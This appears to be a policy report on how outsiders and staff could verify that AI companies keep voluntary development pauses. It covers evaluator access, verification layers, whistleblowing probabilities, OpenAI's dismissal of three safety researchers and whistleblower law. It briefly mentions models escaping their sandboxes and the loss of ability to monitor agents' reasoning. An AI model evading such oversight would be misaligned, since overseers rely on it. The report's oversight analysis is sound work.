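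The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports him. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate matter. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

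Checking a pause is a narrower task than auditing a company, though. Six people would need to know which large jobs were running, who had started them and whether anyone was using the halted model. They could concentrate on those records while the pause lasted and would not have to read every risk review. They might manage that for a pause on one large run, but they would have much more trouble with a pause as broad as OpenAI's in September.

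Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. A larger team would not change that. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive a quarrel with one company financially, but it would still lose its access.

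Evaluators also depend on companies for introductions to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In the same article, OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, which helps only if the assessors know whom to ask for.

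The companies have some good reasons for caution. An evaluator who works at several laboratories could carry secrets between them, even unintentionally. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) cites research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Concerns like these justify vetting evaluators and keeping their devices on site. They are a much weaker reason for letting a company decide which of its staff may speak, since an approved employee could reveal the same secrets.

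### A supervisor with the power to stop

None of these evaluators could order a company to honour its pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is a general weakness of AI oversight, because some people can build AI systems, others can check them and others have the authority to stop them, but no structure connects these groups. They propose a supervisor who can both check a system and stop it.

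The proposal calls for companies to take only the first of its three steps now. First, a company would publish who has the power to stop its systems and how it makes important decisions, which it can do without waiting for rivals. Later, a contract would give an outsider the authority to stop the company's work. Eventually, a law would make the arrangement permanent. The paper cites banking supervision as a precedent, which began as an agreement among the banks before statutes made it binding.

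The supervisor would read a full record of each important decision, including who challenged it beforehand and what they said. The public would see a summary that named the person who made the decision but not those who objected, so that junior employees could object without suffering for it. A company would also have to show that somebody had used or tested its stop procedure under independent observation, or admit that nobody had. Such a test might have prevented the confusion among OpenAI's staff over who should stop the training run on 20 September.

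A supervisor with this power would address the complaint that evaluators can only publish their findings, but staff might talk less freely to someone who could halt their project the same day because of what they said. A company could also let the supervisor's contract lapse. A supervisor at one laboratory would have no authority over the others, so staff might comply and still believe that they were pausing alone. The paper therefore recommends that each company state publicly whether it would stay paused if competitors continued.

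### Six layers of verification

Most of the detailed work on checking limits to AI development concerns agreements between countries, which have even less reason to trust one another than companies do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to design a system for checking such agreements. Their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, had not been peer reviewed.

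The paper gives inspectors two tasks. They have to confirm that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Six largely independent layers of evidence would contribute to both tasks.

| Layer | What it would observe | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Traces of activity that the chips log for confidential analysis | Chip designs that all sides have vetted; insecure chips may need replacing |
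| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with the declared work | Suitable taps, secure clusters to analyse the data, and a proven method of analysis |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements such as power use, compared with what the declared work should need | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and reliable estimates of expected use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | How many people are involved in a violation, and how loyal they are |
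| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Whether interviewers can tell when somebody is lying |
| National intelligence | Information from human sources, intercepted signals and computer systems | Third parties can hardly check it, and it is more adversarial |

The first three layers would give inspectors the most direct evidence, but much of the technology does not exist or is untested under pressure. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on these layers if they invest in research and pilot programmes. They consider the three layers that depend on people the most readily available, because these need little new technology, but admit that their effectiveness is unclear.

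The design would need changes before an oversight body could use it for a pause at a company. It covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, whereas the pauses of 2026 mostly lasted days or weeks. It would also work much better for a pause that shut down a whole data centre, because an inspector could check most of what was needed with a power meter. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused only particular projects, so the chips stayed in use. An inspector would have had to find out what the chips were running, and there are still unsolved technical problems in doing that.

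Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it, and that lie-detection technology is especially open to abuse. They want safeguards such as analysis methods that keep a developer's data confidential and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement.

Who would know that a company had broken a pause depends on what it had promised to stop. A large training run involves engineers who allocate computing power, researchers who prepare the data and watch the results, and data centre operators. Many of them would know that a run was under way, though an operator might not know that the pause covered it. If the company kept using a halted model internally, the people who used it and kept it running would know, and they might all be on a single team. If a model stayed available to a few favoured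 customers, those customers and the staff who managed their accounts would know.

Personnel-based verification relies on what staff know, so it may become weaker as software agents do more of the research. A training run that once needed 50 people might need five. Agents leave logs, which could help an inspector with access to them, but agents do not take concerns to a regulator as an employee might.

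### Why staff may not speak to a reviewer

Homewood and colleagues define a third-party compliance review as an outside assessment of whether a company is following its own safety framework, not of whether the framework is good. The same kind of review could check whether a company was keeping to a pause. The paper cites research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. It also lists self-censorship by employees as one of the practical obstacles.

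Staff could censor themselves for ordinary reasons. They may fear losing their jobs or getting a colleague fired with a careless remark. Some will be unsure whether their confidentiality agreements allow them to answer. An engineer who disliked the pause from the start may also see the reviewer as an opponent, and then a promise of protection will not make her more forthcoming.

The terms of a review can make this worse. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage an employee who wanted to report a breach quietly. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, although Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This rule keeps gossip out of published findings, but it also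 means that an employee's word counts for little without the company's agreement. OpenAI's staff read these terms weeks after the company had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute about sharing information with outsiders.

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would address the most obvious of these fears. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to treat METR's team as colleagues, which may also help, because an employee seen talking to them would only be doing what the company asked. Reviewers could also interview everyone on the teams that a pause affects, so that managers could not tell from the calendar who had spoken up.

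Homewood and colleagues suggest addressing the general difficulties of reviews with methods from ordinary auditing, such as choosing a competent reviewer and appointing someone inside the company to coordinate the work. A coordinator saves time but should not sit in on the interviews. They also suggest giving employees a lightly redacted copy of the findings under a confidentiality agreement. Staff have more reason to speak next time if they can see that earlier reports led to repairs and that nobody was punished for them.

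### The chance that someone reports a breach

Even if each employee is very unlikely to report a breach, the chance that somebody will can be high. If 50 people know their company is breaking a pause, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of at least one report is therefore about 64%.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. People in the same company share managers, rumours and memories of what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose there is an even chance that the mood is open, in which case each of the 50 people reports with probability 0.04, and an even chance that everyone is too frightened to report. Each person's average probability of reporting is still 0.02, but the chance of at least one report falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.96^50), or about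 0.44. If the mood is open only one time in ten, and each person then reports with probability 0.2, the average is still 0.02 but the chance of at least one report is only about 0.10. At the extreme, all 50 make the same choice and the chance is 0.02, the same as if only one person knew.

In general, with n people who know and a probability p of reporting that varies with the mood they share,

P(at least one report) = 1 − E[(1 − p)^n],

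where E is the average over the possible moods. Because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, any variation in the shared mood makes silence more likely, even if the average willingness to report stays the same. An oversight body that surveyed staff and found an average willingness of 2% could not tell from that figure whether its chance of hearing about a breach was nearer 64% or 2%.

Loyalty to the team may also lower the average probability that a person reports. If it cuts each person's probability to 0.005, the chance of at least one report drops to about 0.22, even if everyone decides independently.

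Interviews raise the chance that somebody reveals a breach, because answering a question takes less courage than volunteering information. In the original case, suppose that a reviewer questions ten of the 50 in private and each of those ten reveals the breach with probability 0.2. The chance that somebody speaks rises from 0.64 to about 0.95, again assuming independence. But the interviews add nothing if the company picks the interviewees and includes none of the 50, so the dispute over who chooses the employees that evaluators meet can affect whether a breach is revealed.

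A single report does not prove a breach either. In the original case, the chance of two or more independent reports is about 0.26, so a reviewer would often have one person's word against the company's. Some reports will also be wrong. If 2,000 other employees each mistakenly report a breach with probability 0.001, the reviewer should expect two false reports on average, even if the company is keeping its promise. To tell true reports from false ones, the reviewer needs access to records of what the company's computers have been doing. This is one reason to combine staff reports with technical checks.

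All these probabilities are invented. Nobody knows how likely an AI company's employee is to report a broken pause.

### What a clean report is worth to a rival's staff

Checks can also increase compliance at other companies. Homewood and colleagues note that reviews give AI companies evidence about their competitors' safety measures, which matters because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. Staff at a rival company can use this evidence when deciding whether to keep to their own pause.

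How much a clean report should reassure them depends on how likely the check was to catch a breach. Let b be an employee's estimate of the chance that a rival is pausing, and d the chance that the check would expose the rival if it were not. If there are no false alarms, a clean report should raise her estimate to

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − d)).

Suppose she starts at 0.3, below the threshold of 0.4 in the earlier example. If d is 0.64, as it was when the 50 employees decided independently, a clean report raises her estimate to about 0.54 and she complies. If there is an even chance that the mood at the rival is fearful, d is 0.44 and her estimate rises to about 0.43, barely enough for her to comply. If people there feel able to speak only one time in ten, d is 0.10 and her estimate rises only to 0.32, so she does not comply even if the rival has stopped. A company that frightens its staff into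 silence therefore makes its pauses less believable to everyone else.

The same reasoning applies within a company. Staff on one project often cannot see what other teams are doing, so a reviewer's findings could assure them that those teams have also stopped. Neither kind of assurance would persuade someone who would rather get ahead than pause.

The news also has to arrive on time. If OpenAI had granted an evaluator the publication rights that METR has at Anthropic, the evaluator could have told the public between 1 and 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training. METR now has agreements with both companies, so in principle it could tell the staff of each whether the other was keeping a pause, without passing on trade secrets. But its announced work at OpenAI covers only one training run and perhaps a second test of the company's monitoring, so for now it could properly check a pause only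 at Anthropic.

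## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, autumn 2026

Outside evaluators depend on staff for much of what they learn about a company. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR, and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but they say its reasons were a pretext. The dispute was not about a pause, but it would give an employee who later found OpenAI breaking one good reason to hesitate before telling anyone.

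### The leak inquiry

Korbak and Balesni studied how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute and helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

In August Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that AI companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Like a joint pause, this needed rivals to cooperate, and Korbak and colleagues later argued that such an effort could succeed only through extensive contact with outsiders. Balesni says he removed company secrets from the proposal and, once OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it, shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was also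 helping METR to analyse records of the break-in. Korbak used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and OpenAI's internal Slack to message him about that work, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the security staff suspected Greenblatt was the source and wanted to read the three researchers' Signal messages with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings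 and dismissed them.

### What each side says

OpenAI's first public statement said the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its policies. OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved or who received it.

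The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for firing them. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was for the way he had communicated with METR, with no details of what he had said or when, although talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was repeated access to an executive's email.

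The public has little basis for judging the dispute over Wang. She says that OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it to the executive within minutes. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that the access was not the problem, but the Journal's report does not say what the problem was.

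OpenAI also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Both points could be true, because disappearing messages protect against theft but also make it harder for an employer to check what was sent. An innocent employee who uses them loses a record that might clear her.

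On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies. They denied being The Information's source and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

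The day before the letter was published, an OpenAI research leader strongly agreed with its recommendations in a memo to staff. The letter had recommended that the company keep outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor models, and let staff talk openly with other safety researchers. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October, saying that the investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It also said that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the reply in full. Balesni invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, but predicted that it would not.

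People who suspect a pretext point out that OpenAI held the meetings at the same time but gave different reasons for the dismissals. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, called the stated reasons weak and probably a pretext. All three researchers had publicly criticised the direction of AI development, and Korbak had argued inside OpenAI that METR needed more access. He believes the company dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

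There are also reasons to take OpenAI's account seriously. A leak inquiry can uncover different violations by different people, and a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details, as the blogger thezvi concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism. Korbak once wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the same petition for slower development as Wang, so signing it was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. The public evidence does not settle which account is right.

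### Developments up to December

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, they asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including people who had talked to oversight bodies. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

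The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. But OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October and said so publicly six days before the date of their letter. Even lawmakers with a particular interest in the pause seem not to have known that it had ended.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. It did not, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. All three researchers criticised the terms. In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this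 was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and that nobody had a good answer.

### Silence, an internal report or an outside one

An employee who learns that her company is breaking a pause can keep quiet, report it inside the company, or tell someone outside. The dismissals make going outside the company look riskier, even to colleagues who doubt the researchers' account.

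Say that stopping the breach is worth G to her, that a report has a chance w of stopping it, and that it has a chance r of costing her the job, a loss of J. Compared with silence, the report is then worth

wG − rJ.

Let G be 4 and J be 10. An internal report is unlikely to work but fairly safe, so w is 0.2, r is 0.02, and the report is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.6. An outside report is more likely to work but a little more dangerous. If w is 0.5 and r is 0.05, it is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, so she chooses the outside report.

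Then she hears about the dismissals. Let q be the chance, in her view, that OpenAI punished the three for talking to outsiders. If it did, she puts her own risk from an outside report at 0.5, and if it did not, at 0.05 as before. Her overall risk is now

r = 0.5q + 0.05(1 − q).

When q is 0.2, r is 0.14 and an outside report is worth 0.6, the same as an internal one. Above 0.2 she prefers to report internally, and above one third an outside report is worse than silence. She can therefore think OpenAI is probably telling the truth and still decide not to talk to METR.

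Unclear rules can have the same effect. Suppose she is certain that the three broke a real policy, so q is 0, but doesn't know exactly what the policy forbids. If she thinks she has a 14% chance of breaking it by accident, r is again 0.14. A company that dismissed people for good reasons would still deter reports if its other employees didn't know what those reasons were. These numbers are invented. Some people would report a breach almost regardless of the consequences for themselves.

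Internal reporting matters more if outside reporting seems too dangerous, but it may not work. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time, according to the Casar letter, which cites The New York Times. An employee who remembers that reply might set w for an internal report well below 0.2. If w is 0.05, the internal report in the example has no more value than staying silent.

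News of the dismissals broke on 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed training. A researcher who thought the company was resuming too early would have been deciding whether to say so just as she learned that METR's main contact had lost his job. OpenAI had chosen to end its own pause, so she might also have struggled to name a rule it had broken.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute. Two other former employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, publicly criticised the dismissals, which Mishkin wrote would chill any dissent by staff. Both had already left OpenAI, so they were judging how staff would react, not reporting their own fear.

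According to thezvi, nobody at OpenAI had commented on the dispute, and most outsiders who discussed it believed the researchers. Employees might have kept quiet out of fear, but also to respect their former colleagues' privacy, on legal advice, or because they thought the company was right.

Some fear of retaliation predates 2026. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

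Earlier dismissals at OpenAI also ended in disputes that outsiders could not settle. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that in 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the real cause was that he had taken security concerns to the board. He also says he was one of the few employees who had refused to sign the November 2023 letter demanding the board's resignation, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

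These cases do not prove a pattern of retaliation, because employees who raise concerns can also commit misconduct. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove that the executive's 2026 dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff draw a lesson from this. A better measure of the effect would be the number of reports OpenAI received before and after October, or the number of employees who contacted METR. OpenAI and METR presumably have these figures and could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

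### Reporting inside the company

OpenAI's board announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, when it published the outcome of the investigation into Altman's conduct. The main advantage of such a hotline over most laws is that it can take a complaint about a broken pause even if the breach is legal. Its weakness is that the company receives the complaint, investigates it and decides what to do. The company's board may never have agreed to the pause.

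In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out, or to the board if the report concerned that officer. It also promised to protect them from retaliation. An employee could have used this process to report a broken pause if the policy required the pause. If Anthropic had merely agreed to an oversight body's request, continuing the work might not have counted as a breach, though the officer could still have looked into it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, so breaking a pause would now breach the policy in fewer cases.

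### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity. The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" called this protection insufficient because many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. Staff who reported that their company had broken a voluntary promise to pause deployment might also be unprotected, since breaking such a promise is not necessarily illegal.

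| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Whether a broken voluntary pause counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | If the company's published framework required the pause, if it lied about the pause, or if continuing was dangerous enough |
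| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | If breaking the pause also breached the Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill, not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal AI-related law, or failure to respond to a specific danger | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor | Probably, if the pause was a response to a specific danger |

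California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If OpenAI committed in its framework to stop training until certain safeguards were ready, then carried on without them, a covered employee could report a breach of the law. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so an employee could have a protected complaint if her company told the public it had paused but secretly carried on. Either rule would be harder to apply to a promise made privately to a board committee.

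The Act's definition of a covered employee may leave out people who would notice a breach. Korbak, Balesni and Wang would probably have qualified, since they worked on safety. An engineer who allocates computing power might see that a supposedly halted training run was still going, but the definition may not cover her because her job is not to assess catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected violation of the law to the government or a manager, but not if the company had only broken a promise.

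SB 53 also does not protect reports to an outside evaluator. The Act would probably not have covered what Korbak said to METR, even if that was the only reason he lost his job, because METR is not a government authority and has no authority over OpenAI's staff. An employee who wants legal protection has to report to the attorney general, even if she might more naturally tell an evaluator working alongside her.

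The Act requires a large developer to let covered employees report internally and anonymously, and to update them each month on its investigation. The developer must also pass reports and responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. This schedule is slow for checking a pause. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days by the company's own count, so it would have ended before the first monthly update was due.

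Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. They must first show that they made a protected report and that it contributed to their dismissal. If they do, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That burden would matter a great deal in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the company cites misconduct it will not describe.

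The EU's directive covers more people and puts a similar burden on the employer. A worker can report to her company or directly to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. She can go public if she has already reported to an authority and no appropriate action followed in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. A company normally has up to three months to give her feedback, which is again longer than any pause OpenAI or Anthropic announced in 2026.

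Breaking a voluntary pause would count only if it also breached the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee could argue that the company met that duty through the pause, so breaking it left a serious risk unaddressed. This argument is plausible but untested. Staff in San Francisco, where both companies have their headquarters, probably could not rely on the directive's employment protections.

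Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect staff who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. This is a useful step beyond SB 53. If an oversight body asked for a pause because a model had attacked a real network, and the company carried on regardless, an employee who reported this could argue that the company had failed to respond appropriately. That argument would be weaker if the pause were meant for studying dangers that nobody has yet identified.

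Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them. The bill was still pending on 5 November. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities do not guarantee it a vote, but the bill already had support from both parties.

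Other federal bills could weaken the state protections. The office of one of the FRONTIER Act's authors says the bill would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Wiblin warns that Anthropic's draft bill would also override most of the main state AI laws. It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower provisions would survive either bill. If they did not, and Congress had not passed Grassley's bill, staff could lose their best protection for reporting that a company had broken a pause.

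Securities law may offer another route. The Legal 500 notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission has settled charges against two investment advisers that exaggerated their use of AI, and that its whistleblower programme can pay for information about fraud. A company that falsely told investors it had paused a dangerous project might face similar charges if the claim was important enough to affect their investment decisions. This route could become more relevant to Anthropic's staff because the company was due to begin trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

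### Trade secrets

AI companies object, with good reason, that protected reporting can expose trade secrets. The design of a leading model may be among the most valuable things a company owns, and its secrecy can't be restored once a rival has learned it. An employee may also misjudge what is secret, or may claim to be reporting a danger when she is helping a competitor. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside evaluators from seeing its intellectual property during the Hugging Face investigation. She could have wanted that without wanting to hide anything about the break-in.

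A report that a company has broken a pause need not contain many secrets. It has to identify the activity that should have stopped, when it continued, and which records to check. It doesn't need to include a model's weights, training methods or architecture. Some secrets would still be at risk, because a rival that learns of a large training run can estimate when to expect a new model. That risk is a reason to send the report to someone with a duty of confidentiality rather than to forbid it.

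The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A company that breaks a voluntary promise to pause deployment may not have violated any law, so an employee who revealed a secret to prove the promise had been broken could not count on this protection.

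The 2024 letter went further, asking companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Its signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and that, once there was an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, staff should use it first. These conditions limit the danger to trade secrets but don't specify who decides that the other processes have failed. During a two-week pause, an employee might have to decide this herself within days.

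A company could remove much of the uncertainty before a pause begins by naming a few recipients, such as an evaluator and a member of the oversight body, and listing the facts that any employee may give them without asking permission. Anthropic has done something similar for METR by encouraging staff to share information except in certain categories, including model architecture, so an employee can check whether what she wants to say is off limits.

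Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and thezvi called those rules a key early test of the company's promises. The November agreements clarified some of the rules, so an employee who follows them is less likely to lose her job over a misunderstanding. But the agreements still make it hard for staff to tell Apollo's team, without OpenAI's knowledge, that a pause has been broken.

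## Staff who want a slower pace: the 2026 letter and the conditional pledge

In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI companies signed a public letter about the pace of AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn. The letter is the largest public record of what staff think about slowing down, but none of the signatories promised to stop any work.

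### What the letter asked for

The organisers published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signers wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

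The signers asked for tools that somebody might use later. They did not ask their employers, or anyone else, to pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* made this clear, but other coverage did not. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) described the letter as a request to slow development until humans can be sure they can control the models.

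*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that the letter's mild wording let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, complained in a response quoted in the post that the letter was "softpedaling". He suspected that readers were supposed to take "address emerging risks" to mean problems such as models escaping their sandboxes, while signers were supposed to mean the danger of machines wiping out humanity. The broad wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also meant that an oversight body could not tell from the list who would support a pause this year.

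### Who signed

Staff in any role at frontier AI companies could sign the letter, and they could withhold their names. Most of the well-known signers are researchers, but the list also includes a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic, and a few people from Microsoft, Amazon and smaller laboratories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from late on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. It lists 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 12 August the total had reached 1,376.

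Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees LinkedIn showed for three companies.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which may have double-counted signers who also left a comment. The Google figure is the least reliable, because some signers work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, and 10,219 is far too low for Google's whole workforce.

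About 4% of the staff in Trask's table had signed, whereas about 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding that its board resign in 2023. Trask made his count within a day of publication, and many of the other 96% may not have seen the letter or may have avoided public statements in general. Their not signing therefore doesn't show that they opposed a slower pace. The signers were unusually senior and included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, who would have a large say in how their companies carried out a pause.

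Signing also carried little risk, at least at the two companies with the most signers. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. OpenAI published a supportive statement. Altman did not sign, according to ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026), but he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers still stayed anonymous, which suggests that some staff saw a risk in speaking even when their leaders agreed with them.

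Signers could witness and report a secret breach of a pause. If they were spread evenly across each company, a team of 20 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one signer at Anthropic and about a 49% chance at OpenAI. Signers probably cluster in certain teams, though, and would not necessarily report a colleague. Even so, a manager who wanted to break a pause secretly would have more trouble finding a team in which nobody cared about the pace of development.

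### Supporting a joint slowdown and pausing alone

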